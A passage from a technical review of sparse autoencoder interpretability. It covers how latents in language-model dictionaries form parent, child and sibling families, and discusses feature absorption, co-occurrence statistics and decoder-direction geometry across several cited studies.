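Part of this pattern comes from the method. A link left out of a maximum spanning tree can't be stronger than the weakest link on the path between its two ends. Two children of one parent are connected through that parent, so the link between them can't be stronger than the weaker of their links to the parent. This limit applies to the normalised counts and the ratio uses the original ones, so the correspondence isn't exact. We should still expect a ratio somewhat above 1 whatever the latents are like. The astronomy ratios are far above that, but the 1.2 in the largest machine-learning autoencoder is hardly evidence of exclusion.

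Both ratios are lowest in the widest autoencoder, but it also had the most active latents per abstract, which gives siblings more chances to fire together. We therefore can't tell from these results whether siblings overlap more as width grows.

Some visual evidence also suggests that siblings fire alone. O'Neill and colleagues took the largest astronomy and machine-learning autoencoders, kept only one family's latents at a time and projected the results onto their main axes of variation. Many documents fell along straight lines, each made up of documents on which just one latent in the family fired. But only a minority of latents, between 23% and 41% depending on the autoencoder, belonged to a family that a language model could describe and predict well.

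### Clusters in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often latents fired on the same token in autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They did not assume that the latents formed hierarchies. For GPT-2, they used autoencoders of seven widths, from 768 to 49,152 latents, and counted a latent as active only if its activation was above 1.5, to reduce noise.

By chance, latents i and j would be expected to fire together n(i)n(j)/N times. The observed counts were more spread out than chance would give, with many pairs firing together less than expected and a smaller number firing together more. Pairs that fired together more than expected became less common as the autoencoders got wider.

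The average co-occurrence of a pair also fell, mostly because the number of possible pairs grows much faster with width than the number of active pairs. Clarke and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token levelled off at around 30 in GPT-2. Thirty active latents make 435 pairs at any width, while the number of possible pairs at width 49,152 is about 4,100 times the number at 768. Comparing co-occurrence with chance is more informative because the chance level also falls with width.

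Clarke and colleagues found clusters by computing the Jaccard similarity of every pair of latents and removing weak links until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Most latents ended up isolated, and the rest formed clusters whose average size shrank as dictionary width increased in both models. The fraction of latents in a cluster also fell, then levelled off. The 200-latent limit may have caused some of that fall, since 200 latents is more than a quarter of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.4% of the widest. Jaccard similarity also gives little weight to links between a broad parent and a narrow child, which is partly why Clarke and colleagues chose it. Their method would therefore miss many families like animal and dog.

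Even so, several of their clusters look like a parent surrounded by its children. In a GPT-2 autoencoder with 24,576 latents, one cluster had a hub linked to seven other latents, one for each day of the week. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front. The Monday latent fires on both tokens, while the hub fires only on the one without the space, about as strongly as the Monday latent. The hub therefore marks a missing space before any day of the week, rather than days of the week in general, and it has low coverage of a day latent that fires mostly on tokens with a space. On its own, the hub looked like a second Tuesday latent, and Clarke and colleagues could interpret it only by looking at the rest of the cluster.

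They found the same shape for the months of the year, and for groups of words where the hub separated "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, "-ist" from "-ism", or singular from plural names for a country's citizens. The hub in a hub-and-spoke co-occurrence graph can therefore be a property that cuts across the family rather than a broader concept.

A cluster in Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantity comes closer to a parent with children. Its hub fires in every case and fires alone for a plain "one of". The other three latents respond to "one of" with a stated total (as in "one of five members"), "some of" and "all of". Here siblings do fire together. The "some of" and "all of" latents are both active on "most of". When the "some of" latent is stronger, the phrase tends to be "many of", and when the "all of" latent is stronger, it tends to be "almost all of". The dictionary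 seems to represent quantities between "some" and "all" by mixing these two latents.

The amount of mixing may depend on how sparse the autoencoder is. The autoencoder with this cluster had an L0 of about 80. In another of the same width with an L0 of 22, Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster with more distinct categories and apparently less mixing. This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that siblings exclude each other more when each active latent is penalized more heavily.

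Siblings can also fire together when a word is ambiguous. One GPT-2 cluster has latents for different uses of "how", including questions ("how are you?") and degree ("how difficult this is"). On clear examples, the latent for one use dominated. Several were active on phrases such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that such overlaps could be used to measure a model's uncertainty about meaning. They found these clusters by looking through plots for interpretable ones, so the examples don't show how often siblings fire together for these reasons.

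Some latents are missing from clusters where we would expect them. The cluster of months had no latent for May, although the autoencoder had one. In Gemma 2 2B, a cluster of number words covered "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect the words from "one" to "ten" and compared its direction with the autoencoder's latents. The latent for "one" was closer to the classifier's direction than the latents in the cluster were, but it hardly ever fired with any of them, so grouping by co-occurrence left it out. They suggest absorption might be involved.

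### Do latents that fire together lie close together?

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) compared co-occurrence with decoder geometry across a whole dictionary, a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B in blocks of 256 tokens and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block. They then grouped the latents by co-occurrence and, separately, by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed.

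They repeated this with five measures of co-occurrence: Jaccard similarity, phi, the Dice score, the overlap coefficient and the simple matching coefficient. The Dice score is twice the shared count divided by the sum of the two frequencies, so it ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard similarity. The overlap coefficient divides the shared count by the smaller frequency, so it equals coverage if the child is the rarer latent. The simple matching coefficient is the share of blocks where both latents fire or neither does, so it is high for almost any two rare latents.

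Phi gave the best agreement with geometry. To estimate how much agreement chance would produce, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the geometric groups many times. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled average. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its decoder direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above what random directions gave. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relationship, since with 16,000 latents even a weak one can be many standard deviations from chance.

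The groups were also much larger than split families. With two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English group split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. In a block of 256 tokens, a timetable can activate the latents for Monday and Tuesday even if they never fire on the same token. Li and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with siblings never firing on the same token. It shows that latents for the same subject area, which siblings nearly always share, tend to have similar directions.

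A latent's phi coefficient with its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity was also higher than with randomly chosen latents, though the difference was smaller at the model's first layer than in its middle layers.

O'Neill and colleagues found no such structure in their abstract embeddings. They rearranged the decoder matrix in two ways, and neither revealed blocks of similar directions, although the same autoencoders had clear blocks in their co-occurrence matrices. This suggests that families can be clear in the firing patterns even when they are hard to see in the directions. The result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who used a different test on different data.

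Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two latents can have similar directions without having similar firing patterns, and vice versa. They also relate both kinds of similarity to causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when we remove each latent's contribution. If the output depends linearly on the activations, the causal similarity of two latents is the product of their activation similarity and the cosine between their decoder directions after the model maps them to the output. Causal similarity is therefore zero for siblings that never fire on the same token, even if they change the output in the same way when they fire. Grouping latents by this measure would put such siblings in different groups.

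### False parents

Activation coverage is the usual way to look for a parent latent in the same dictionary, but *Tree SAE* shows how it can fail. The paper's examples come from autoencoders with about 24,600 latents, trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small.

One latent fired on 20% of the test tokens. Its decoder direction was close to the direction along which the activations vary most, and the tokens it fired on had no recognisable theme. Yet most of the narrower, interpretable latents fired only on tokens where it also fired, so the usual rule would make it their parent.

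The paper attributes the latent's perfect coverage of its children to how often it fires, but frequency alone can't explain it. A latent that fired on 20% of tokens independently of its children would cover only about 20% of each child's firings. Here, all of the children's firings fall within that 20%. The autoencoder's design may contribute, because a latent can fire only when its assigned parent does, which makes coverage perfect for every assigned pair.

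Phi would be less misleading than coverage when a latent fires often. Suppose we add a latent to the invented animal family that fires on 200,000 of the million tokens, including 290 of the 300 dog tokens. Its coverage of the dog latent is 0.97, close to the animal latent's 0.98. But its phi coefficient with the dog latent is only 0.03, compared with 0.54 for the animal latent, because a latent that fires so often would share many more tokens with the dog latent by chance.

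False parents can also be fairly narrow. Another latent fired mainly on expressions of time such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". It had three children by coverage. Two were more specific time latents, but the third fired on names of political parties and their members, such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fired only weakly on those tokens, but coverage counts any activation above zero.

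Masked cosine similarity uses activation strengths, but it stays the same if we multiply all of one latent's activations by a constant, so a parent that fires weakly but evenly on a child's tokens can still score high. Some researchers therefore scale the score by each latent's maximum activation. *Tree SAE* compared four versions of the score, using either actual activations or ones and zeros, each with and without scaling. The unscaled version with ones and zeros, which is close to plain coverage, found the most pairs that passed the paper's own test for parents and children. The scaled version with actual activations found the fewest. The comparison used only the paper's own kind of autoencoder, so the ranking might differ for others.

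A similar mistake occurred in a Matryoshka autoencoder, where one of two children with coverage of about 0.98 was unrelated to the parent. In the paper's example from an ordinary TopK autoencoder, all five children with coverage above 0.98 were related to the parent, although one fitted less well. High coverage is therefore still useful evidence that a child is related to its parent. Across 100 parents in each TopK autoencoder, children with higher coverage were also more likely to pass the paper's second test, at every sparsity level tried.

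### The reconstruction condition

This second test asks whether the parent helps to reconstruct the child's concept. Let d* be the direction of that concept in the model's activations, and let d_p and d_c be the decoder directions of the parent and child, all of length 1. The reconstruction score is

S = min(d*·d_p, d*·d_c)

It is high only if both decoder directions point partly along d*.

Comparing the decoder directions d_p and d_c directly would be simpler, but it could miss real parents. If the parent fires whenever the child does, the parent's contribution is already in the reconstruction, and the child needs to add only the part specific to it. d_p and d_c could then be at right angles. In that case, the concept direction would lie between them, at an angle t to d_p, and the score would be the smaller of cos(t) and sin(t). The score would be at most 0.71, when the parent and child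 contribute equally.

The measured cosines are small. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine between the two decoder directions was 0.060 in a TopK autoencoder and 0.044 in an autoencoder of the paper's own design. A typical cosine between random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions is about 0.036. These pairs are much closer to orthogonal than those in the a-prefix family, where Peng and colleagues' coefficients gave parent–child cosines of about 0.35. But some of the perfect-coverage pairs have false parents, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to unrelated pairs.

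The model's own concept direction isn't available, so the paper estimates d* with the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. In its larger tests, a pair passes if both decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary closest to the probe.

This cut-off is sensible because a true parent should usually be closer to d* than the child's siblings are. If the child's decoder direction contains the whole concept, then under the cone model the parent's cosine with d* is cos(t) and each sibling's is only cos²(t), assuming the child-specific parts are orthogonal. If each child's direction contains only its child-specific part, the siblings' cosines with d* are zero. The parent should therefore be near the top of the list even when the child has many siblings.

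Both false parents fail this test. For ten latents that the dense latent covered, it ranked only within the closest 20,000 or so of the 24,600. The time latent scored well with its two real children and poorly with the political one.

The reconstruction condition can't replace coverage, though. One of the time latent's real children responds to "Monday", but the probe for it was closer to a latent for numerical prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", than to the time latent. By direction alone, the prefix latent would be the better parent. The coverage condition is meant to exclude it by requiring a parent to be general enough to fire on the child's tokens.

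The probe also has weaknesses. It learns from the child latent's firings, so it treats any instances of the concept that the child misses as counterexamples. Like the encoder, it is a detector, so its direction for telling dogs from other animals may contain less of "animal" than the dog concept does. This would lower a true parent's score.

### Parents that coverage misses

A rule that requires coverage also rejects some true parents. Under absorption, the parent does not fire on the child's tokens, so its coverage of that child is low or zero. For example, the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short".

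Suvorikova and colleagues' simplified model of absorption makes the disagreement with geometry exact. Suppose a general concept has direction g and a specific one has direction s, at right angles to it. Wherever the specific concept is present, the general one is too, with c times its strength. One dictionary can represent these tokens with two latents. Another can use a single child latent with direction

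(s + c g) / √(1 + c²)

and let the general latent fire only on the remaining tokens. Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction. In the second, the parent and child never fire together, so coverage and every cosine between their activations are zero. But the cosine between their decoder directions is c/√(1 + c²), which is 0.71 if the two concepts are equally strong and 0.89 if the general one is twice as strong.

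This pair would pass the reconstruction condition but fail the coverage condition, so a search that requires both would miss it. To find absorbed children, we would have to look for pairs with a high decoder cosine and little or no co-occurrence, then check that the parent's concept is present on the child's tokens.

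## Why siblings share a direction but seldom fire together

Siblings can have similar decoder directions because each one's direction contains some of their parent's. Training for sparsity favors this arrangement, since a child latent that includes the parent's direction can fire alone where the parent and child would otherwise both fire. This arrangement works best when siblings fire on different tokens. The language model may also represent related concepts with similar directions, but this is harder to show because the same activations often fit both explanations.

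### Two explanations of the clusters

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the clusters exist in the model itself. Suppose a model has several concepts for a full stop, one for each kind of context. Whichever one is active, the next token probably starts with a space and a capital letter, so they should all affect the neurons in similar ways. Their vectors would then point in similar directions.

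Some of the evidence came from the tokens that split latents promote. At width 512, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted general nouns such as "denominator" and "theorem". At width 16,384, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text promoted "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". The more specific latents therefore pick up differences that matter to the model's predictions. But this doesn't explain why their directions are similar. A model with one concept for "the" and another for abstract algebra could also promote "quotient" and "subgroup" by adding the two.

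A rival explanation, set out early by Till (2024) in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, is that siblings share a direction because they represent combinations with a concept in common. Suppose the model has nearly orthogonal concepts for "the", mathematical prose and physics writing. An autoencoder with one latent per concept has to fire two latents on "the" in a mathematics text, but an autoencoder with a latent for the combination can fire just one. If their parts are equally strong, the combinations "the + mathematics" and "the + physics" have a cosine of about 0.5, even though none of the underlying concepts are similar.

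A wider autoencoder has room for longer combinations. "The + mathematics + topology" and "the + mathematics + algebra" share two of their three parts, so their cosine is 0.67. On this account, splitting reflects the autoencoder's spare capacity and which concepts often appear together. Till also warned that combinations of common concepts could take up latents that could otherwise represent rarer concepts.

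A hierarchy is the extreme case, because the child concept never appears without its parent.

### The algebra of absorption

Chanin and colleagues worked through this case. Let f₁ be the parent concept's direction and f₂ the child-specific part, both of length 1 and at right angles. A token with only the parent concept has activation f₁, and a token with the child concept has activation f₁ + f₂. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child latent absorbs:

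parent latent: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁

child latent: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

There are no biases. On a parent-only token, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent stays silent, so the reconstruction is f₁. On a child token, the child latent fires at 1 and the parent latent at

(f₁ − δf₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ

The reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so reconstruction error gives no advantage to the dictionary with δ = 0, which we would find easiest to interpret. The sparsity penalty therefore determines δ. The activations on a child token add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty falls as δ rises, and at δ = 1 only the child latent fires.

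In this version the child's decoder vector has length √(1 + δ²), but autoencoders with an L1 penalty usually keep decoder directions at length 1. To make up for the shorter vector, the child latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²), and the total activation becomes

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty is 2 without absorption and √2 ≈ 1.41 with full absorption, a 29% reduction. Its slope, δ/√(1 + δ²) − 1, is always negative, so every small increase in δ lowers the penalty. Gradient-based training can therefore reach full absorption in small steps.

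The same decoder vectors determine the angles. The cosine between the child and its parent is δ/√(1 + δ²). If a sibling has absorbed the parent to the same degree and its child-specific part f₃ is orthogonal to f₂, the cosine between the siblings is δ²/(1 + δ²). This is the cone model with orthogonal child-specific parts and an angle determined by δ.

| δ | Parent latent's activation on a child token | Total activation | Parent–child cosine | Sibling cosine |
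|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

These cosines assume that the parent concept and the child-specific part are equally strong. The cosine is lower when the parent is weaker, as in Suvorikova and colleagues' model of absorption. If the parent has a small strength c, a separate latent for it would add c to the total activation, while absorbing it adds only about c²/2, so absorption avoids almost all of the increase. The cosine can therefore be low even when absorption is complete.

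### What happens when siblings occur together

If a token contains both child concepts and their parent once, its activation is f₁ + f₂ + f₃. With unscaled decoder vectors, two fully absorbed siblings that both fire at 1 add the parent's direction twice. The parent latent can't remove the surplus, because its activation can't be negative. The error is smallest when each sibling fires at 2/3, which still leaves a squared error of 1/3, or about 11% of the token activation's squared length of 3.

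Absorption does not reduce accuracy for siblings like the days of the week, which rarely apply to the same token. Siblings that often occur together need some correction, such as an extra latent for the combination.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analysed a different model, in which every active child brings its own copy of the parent's direction. If v is the parent's direction and α is the size of each child-specific part rᵢ, a token with k children has activation

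x = kv + α(r₁ + … + rₖ)

Separate child latents reconstruct this perfectly, at a cost of λ for each of the k active latents. A single parent latent costs λ once but loses all the child-specific parts, which adds an error of α²k. The parent latent alone is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for two active children and approaches α² for many. With only one active child, no penalty is high enough to favor merging, because either choice uses one latent and the child latent leaves no error. So an autoencoder under strong sparsity pressure should merge siblings that often occur together and keep separate latents for those that occur alone. This may be part of why the siblings we find in a dictionary seldom fire together.

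Zhang and colleagues call the merger into a single parent latent "absorption", which is almost the reverse of how Chanin and colleagues use the term. On artificial data, trained TopK autoencoders switched to the parent latent within one step of the predicted firing budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept the parent and the child-specific parts together.

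They also tested decoder directions in the language model Pythia-160m. They compared how well each dictionary matched a family's shared direction and its individual children, then checked whether the difference followed the order that the threshold predicts. On held-out families, the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, both in the predicted direction. This is only indirect support, because they had to estimate the threshold for real families. They had also replaced their preregistered measure, which depended mainly on family size.

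### A condition on the best dictionary

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved more generally that if a dictionary minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty, no latent in it fires only when another is firing, unless the two have the same direction.

The condition for a single pair is fairly simple. Let m be the child latent's average activation over all tokens and z its activation on one token, and define

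r = (z − m)/m

The negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie between the smallest and largest values of r on tokens where the parent latent is silent. In a strict hierarchy, the child latent is also silent on all those tokens. Since r is −1 whenever the child is silent, the cosine must be 1. For any other angle, a small change to the activations would lower the loss.

Splitting and absorption both satisfy the rule by making the latents mutually exclusive. Suppose a child latent fires at strength 1 on 5% of tokens, and the parent latent fires on none of those tokens. Then r reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 while the parent is inactive, and any cosine from −1 to 1 is allowed.

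In an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no violations of the pairwise rule among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs. This is compatible with the dictionaries in which parents fire on nearly all of their children's tokens, because the rule is very lenient. A latent that fires rarely has a tiny average activation, so a single clear firing without the parent is usually enough to satisfy the rule, and a pair could pass even if the parent fires on 99.9% of the child's tokens.

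Violations did appear when Dorrell ran the same autoencoder on French or German Wikipedia or on code. One latent detected French loan words in the English training data. On French Wikipedia it fired very widely, including whenever a latent for words like "as" fired, so in that activation data it looked like the other latent's parent. Whether two latents look like parent and child can therefore depend on the text we measure them on.

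### Experiments with known concepts

Researchers can test these predictions on artificial data, where they choose the concepts. Chanin and colleagues placed four orthogonal concepts in 50 dimensions. One appeared in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. An autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently.

They then made one of the rarer concepts appear only with the common one, keeping the rarer concept's overall frequency at 5%. The common concept's latent stopped firing when the rarer concept was present, and the rarer concept's latent had a decoder direction that was the sum of the two concepts' directions. The other two latents didn't change. Co-occurrence alone was therefore enough to make one latent's decoder direction point partly along another's, although the concepts' directions were orthogonal.

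Absorption was only partial when the parent concept's strength varied. On an input where both concepts had strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22. If the child latent has a unit decoder and supplies all of the child-specific part, it also supplies √(1.27² − 1) = 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent latent adds the missing 0.22. When the parent concept's strength fell to 0.90, the parent latent fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire. The parent latent had come to correct for inputs where the parent concept was stronger than the amount the child latent supplied.

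Exceptions to the hierarchy weakened absorption much more. When the child concept appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both concepts, so the child latent supplied about a third of the parent's direction. This corresponds to a parent–child cosine of about 0.3 instead of 0.71.

This also happens without an L1 penalty. The group trained a BatchTopK autoencoder, with an average of two active latents per input, on data with 12 concepts. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15% of all inputs. The average input therefore contained 2.14 concepts, slightly more than the autoencoder could represent with one latent each. Absorbing the parent into the child's latent lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit, and the trained autoencoder did absorb it.

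Autoencoders can also learn combinations of concepts that don't form a hierarchy. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), each input combined one of two concepts from one set with one of two from another, like a color and a shape. The autoencoders mostly learned the four pairs, across a hundredfold range of learning rates and penalty coefficients. Some still learned the pairs when 75% of inputs contained just one concept. But this is an easy case for Till's account because there are as many pairs as concepts. With ten concepts in each set, there would be 20 concepts and 100 pairs, so learning the pairs would take five times as many latents as learning the concepts.

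### First letters in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real language models using a task with a known answer, naming the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and compared each probe with the latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders.

The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the cosine for the main "starts with S" latent. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent usually did on other words, so it added a similar amount of the letter's direction. If the probe is taken as the parent concept's direction, a cosine of 0.12 at full absorption means the word-specific part is about eight times as strong as the letter part. A child latent can therefore be nearly orthogonal to its parent and still replace it.

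The researchers removed each latent's contribution one at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had an effect of more than 6, while no other latent's effect reached 0.5. They then took the probe direction out of the "short" latent's contribution and repeated the test. The large effect disappeared, so the model was getting the letter from the part of the child's direction shared with the parent.

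A silent parent latent therefore doesn't show that the concept is absent, because a child latent may be carrying it.

To measure how common absorption was, the group looked at words whose first letter the probe identified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a word as absorbed if the largest effect of any latent on the answer exceeded the next largest by at least 1 and that latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate was the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe got right.

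Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including ones for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in autoencoders that were wider or had a lower L0. This is what we would expect if sparsity pressure causes absorption and a wider dictionary has more word-specific latents to absorb the letter. The measure probably underestimates the rate, because it excludes parents that fire weakly and cases where several children share the parent's direction. It also can't detect absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token.

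### Tied autoencoders

Absorption needs different encoder and decoder directions. The parent latent's encoder has to contain −f₂ so that the latent doesn't fire on child tokens, while its decoder is f₁. A tied autoencoder uses the same directions for both, which should prevent absorption.

In toy experiments from late 2024, tied autoencoders recovered all four orthogonal concepts even when two of them only ever appeared with a third. When given eight latents for four independent concepts, an ordinary autoencoder used one for a combination of two concepts, while a tied one learned the four concepts and left the other latents unused.

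Tying stopped working when there were too few latents. In one test, 20 orthogonal concepts shared 50 dimensions and the autoencoder had five latents. When the concepts were independent, it learned the five that contributed most to the squared error. The experimenters then chose two of those five as children and made a weaker concept, their parent, appear whenever either child did. The parent had no latent of its own. Each child's latent took on part of the parent's direction, along with a small negative amount of the other child's.

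The negative parts affect the geometry. Suppose the siblings' directions, before scaling, are

f₂ + af₁ − bf₃ and f₃ + af₁ − bf₂

Their dot product is a² − 2b, which is zero when b = a²/2. The trained latents were orthogonal, even though both contained the parent's direction. A sibling cosine of zero therefore doesn't rule out a shared parent component.

Language models probably represent more concepts than an autoencoder has latents, so the toy case with too few latents is more realistic. Tied autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed problems that looked like absorption. Newer designs such as *Tree SAE* keep the encoder and decoder directions separate and build parent–child links into the autoencoder instead.

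A missing latent can also affect its parent. Dorrell showed that if "labrador" has no latent and occurs only with "dog", the best "dog" latent has to include some of the labrador direction, even if the two concepts are orthogonal. This may be why, at width 512, the broad latent in the a-prefix family contained small amounts of the two-letter directions.

### How much co-occurrence is too much

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that we can identify a model's concepts from its activations, up to splitting, under certain conditions. One condition limits co-occurrence. For every pair of concepts, the share of one concept's tokens that also contain the other must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of concepts. This share is activation coverage, applied to concepts instead of latents.

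For 256 concepts, 1/√n is 1/16, or about 0.06. Chen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 256 concepts in 48 dimensions, three concepts per input and 2,048 latents. The share of concepts their training method recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

No hierarchy can meet this condition, because the parent is present on all of the child's tokens, which makes the share 1. Siblings may also fail to meet it, since those that share 1% of their tokens reach the limit once the model has 10,000 concepts. The guarantee then doesn't apply to split families, although recovery may still succeed, because the condition is only known to be sufficient for the proof.

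Low co-occurrence isn't enough by itself either. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 concepts in 64 dimensions. Some datasets had no hierarchy, and others had up to 128 parent–child pairs. None of the autoencoders recovered all the concepts, even on the datasets with no hierarchy, where any two concepts shared only about 3% of their tokens.

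None of them had merged a parent and child into one latent either, even when every concept belonged to a pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the latents fired 10 to 28 times as densely as the true concepts. For the typical concept, the closest decoder direction had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference, and 3,300 further runs with a faster training method also produced no full recoveries or mergers.

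These results weaken any argument that infers how a trained dictionary behaves from how the best possible one would. Chanin and colleagues' toy data had four orthogonal concepts, while Plascencia's had four times as many concepts as dimensions, with up to about eight present at once. Absorption is not inevitable in trained autoencoders. But the first-letter experiments found it in real language models, so the artificial data may have been harder in some respects than real activations, or the plain L1 design may have been less effective than the designs researchers normally use.

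### Telling the explanations apart

Absorption shows that siblings can share a direction even when the model's concepts are orthogonal, but it doesn't show that they are orthogonal. In a strict hierarchy where the parent always has the same strength, every child token has activation f₁ + f₂. That activation is equally consistent with a model that adds two separate concepts and a model with one "dog" concept whose vector happens to lie near "animal".

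The "short" experiment doesn't decide between the two accounts either, because both predict that removing the shared part of the direction will remove the letter's effect. On Till's account, the shared part is a separate letter concept. On Bricken and colleagues' account, words that start with the same letter would have similar vectors because they require the same answer.

Till proposed adding a penalty on the cosines between decoder directions. If the model's concepts lie close together, forcing the latents apart should make reconstruction much worse. A commenter tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with an L0 of 17 or 18. That slightly favors Till's view, but orthogonal latents can still be combinations of concepts. In the color-and-shape study, two learned pairs were always at right angles or opposite each other,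 and the penalty didn't help the autoencoder find the true concepts.

Till also suggested checking whether the direction for "the in mathematical prose" is close to the sum of the directions for "the" and "mathematical prose". A match would be more convincing if it also held for combinations that were rare or absent in the autoencoder's training data, because the autoencoder could not have learned those simply from how often they occur.

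The a-prefix family also supports the sparsity account, because its siblings stopped sharing a direction in the largest dictionary. If the model had packed these concepts close together, their directions should have stayed similar. But this is only one family in a text-embedding model, and other families may differ.

Dorrell's analysis also raises a problem for Bricken and colleagues' definition of the model's true features as the set that dictionary learning would return with an unlimited number of latents. The L1 penalty is always larger when two latents fire on a token than when a single latent points in the direction of that token's activation, unless the two have the same direction. An unlimited dictionary would therefore have a latent for every distinct direction in the data, like the uninformative dictionary that Gao and colleagues described.

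The most direct test may be whether the parent's strength on a child's tokens varies independently of the child-specific part. If "dog" is one concept with a fixed vector, the animal and dog-specific parts should rise and fall together. If the model adds two concepts, "animal" could be stronger on one dog token than on another while the dog-specific part stays the same. In the toy experiment with varying strengths, the parent latent's weak firings reflected this variation. Weak parent firings in a real dictionary are worth checking for the same pattern, although an imperfect encoder could also produce them.

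## Families that are not trees

A cluster of latents with similar decoder directions is not always a parent feature and its subtypes. Each latent may represent a combination of concepts, such as a word and the subject of the text, and so belong to two families. The latents may instead cover different ranges of a continuous quantity, such as temperature. Firing patterns help distinguish these cases, but sometimes only when combined with the cosine similarities between decoder directions.

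### Latents that split and merge

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues followed a group of latents for technical writing through dictionaries of increasing width. The 512-wide dictionary had three such latents. The wider dictionaries had separate latents for narrower topics, and for "the" and "a", which come before slightly different noun phrases. One latent for gravitation and field theory promoted words like "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

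In a tree, each latent descends from a single latent at the next smaller width. When the researchers linked latents across widths by masked cosine similarity, however, some refined latents had links to several broader ones. The lenient threshold for links may account for some of the extra links.

We would expect other merges from token-in-context latents, which respond to one token in one kind of text. One of the dictionaries had over a hundred latents that fired mainly on "the" in different contexts. Narrow dictionaries tend to have pure token latents, such as one that fires whenever a word begins with the token "P", and pure context latents. Wider dictionaries replace these with latents for combinations of token and context. Bricken and colleagues suggest treating the combinations as a two-dimensional family, with one axis for the token and one for the context. Covering every combination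 of 100 tokens and 50 contexts takes 5,000 latents, whereas separate latents for each token and each context would total 150.

If the token and context directions are all orthogonal and equally strong, a combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with its token latent and its context latent, and 0.5 with any other combined latent that shares its token or its context. A tree with full absorption gives the same two numbers, so we can't distinguish the two arrangements from one pair of latents, but we can from three. "The" in physics is similar to both "the" in mathematics and "a" in physics, but those two have a cosine of zero with each other. In a tree, three siblings would all be similar to one another.

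Where the broader latents fire is another clue to whether a family is a tree. In a tree, any two ancestors of a latent are nested, so the broader one fires wherever the narrower one does (ignoring absorption). The "the" latent and the mathematics latent both cover "the" in mathematics, but each also fires on many tokens where the other does not.

Real grids are less tidy because a latent can fire outside its own combination. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose, for example, also fires on "this" and "special", which can come before the same noun phrases. The combinations may also be concepts in the model itself. The autoencoders in this study take their input from the model's MLP layer, which is well suited to detecting several conditions at once, so the layer may compute "the in mathematics" as a single concept.

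### Breaking decoder directions into parts

Leask and colleagues used a meta-autoencoder to look for shared parts. A meta-autoencoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another autoencoder instead of on activations. They trained a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, with about four meta-latents active per direction.

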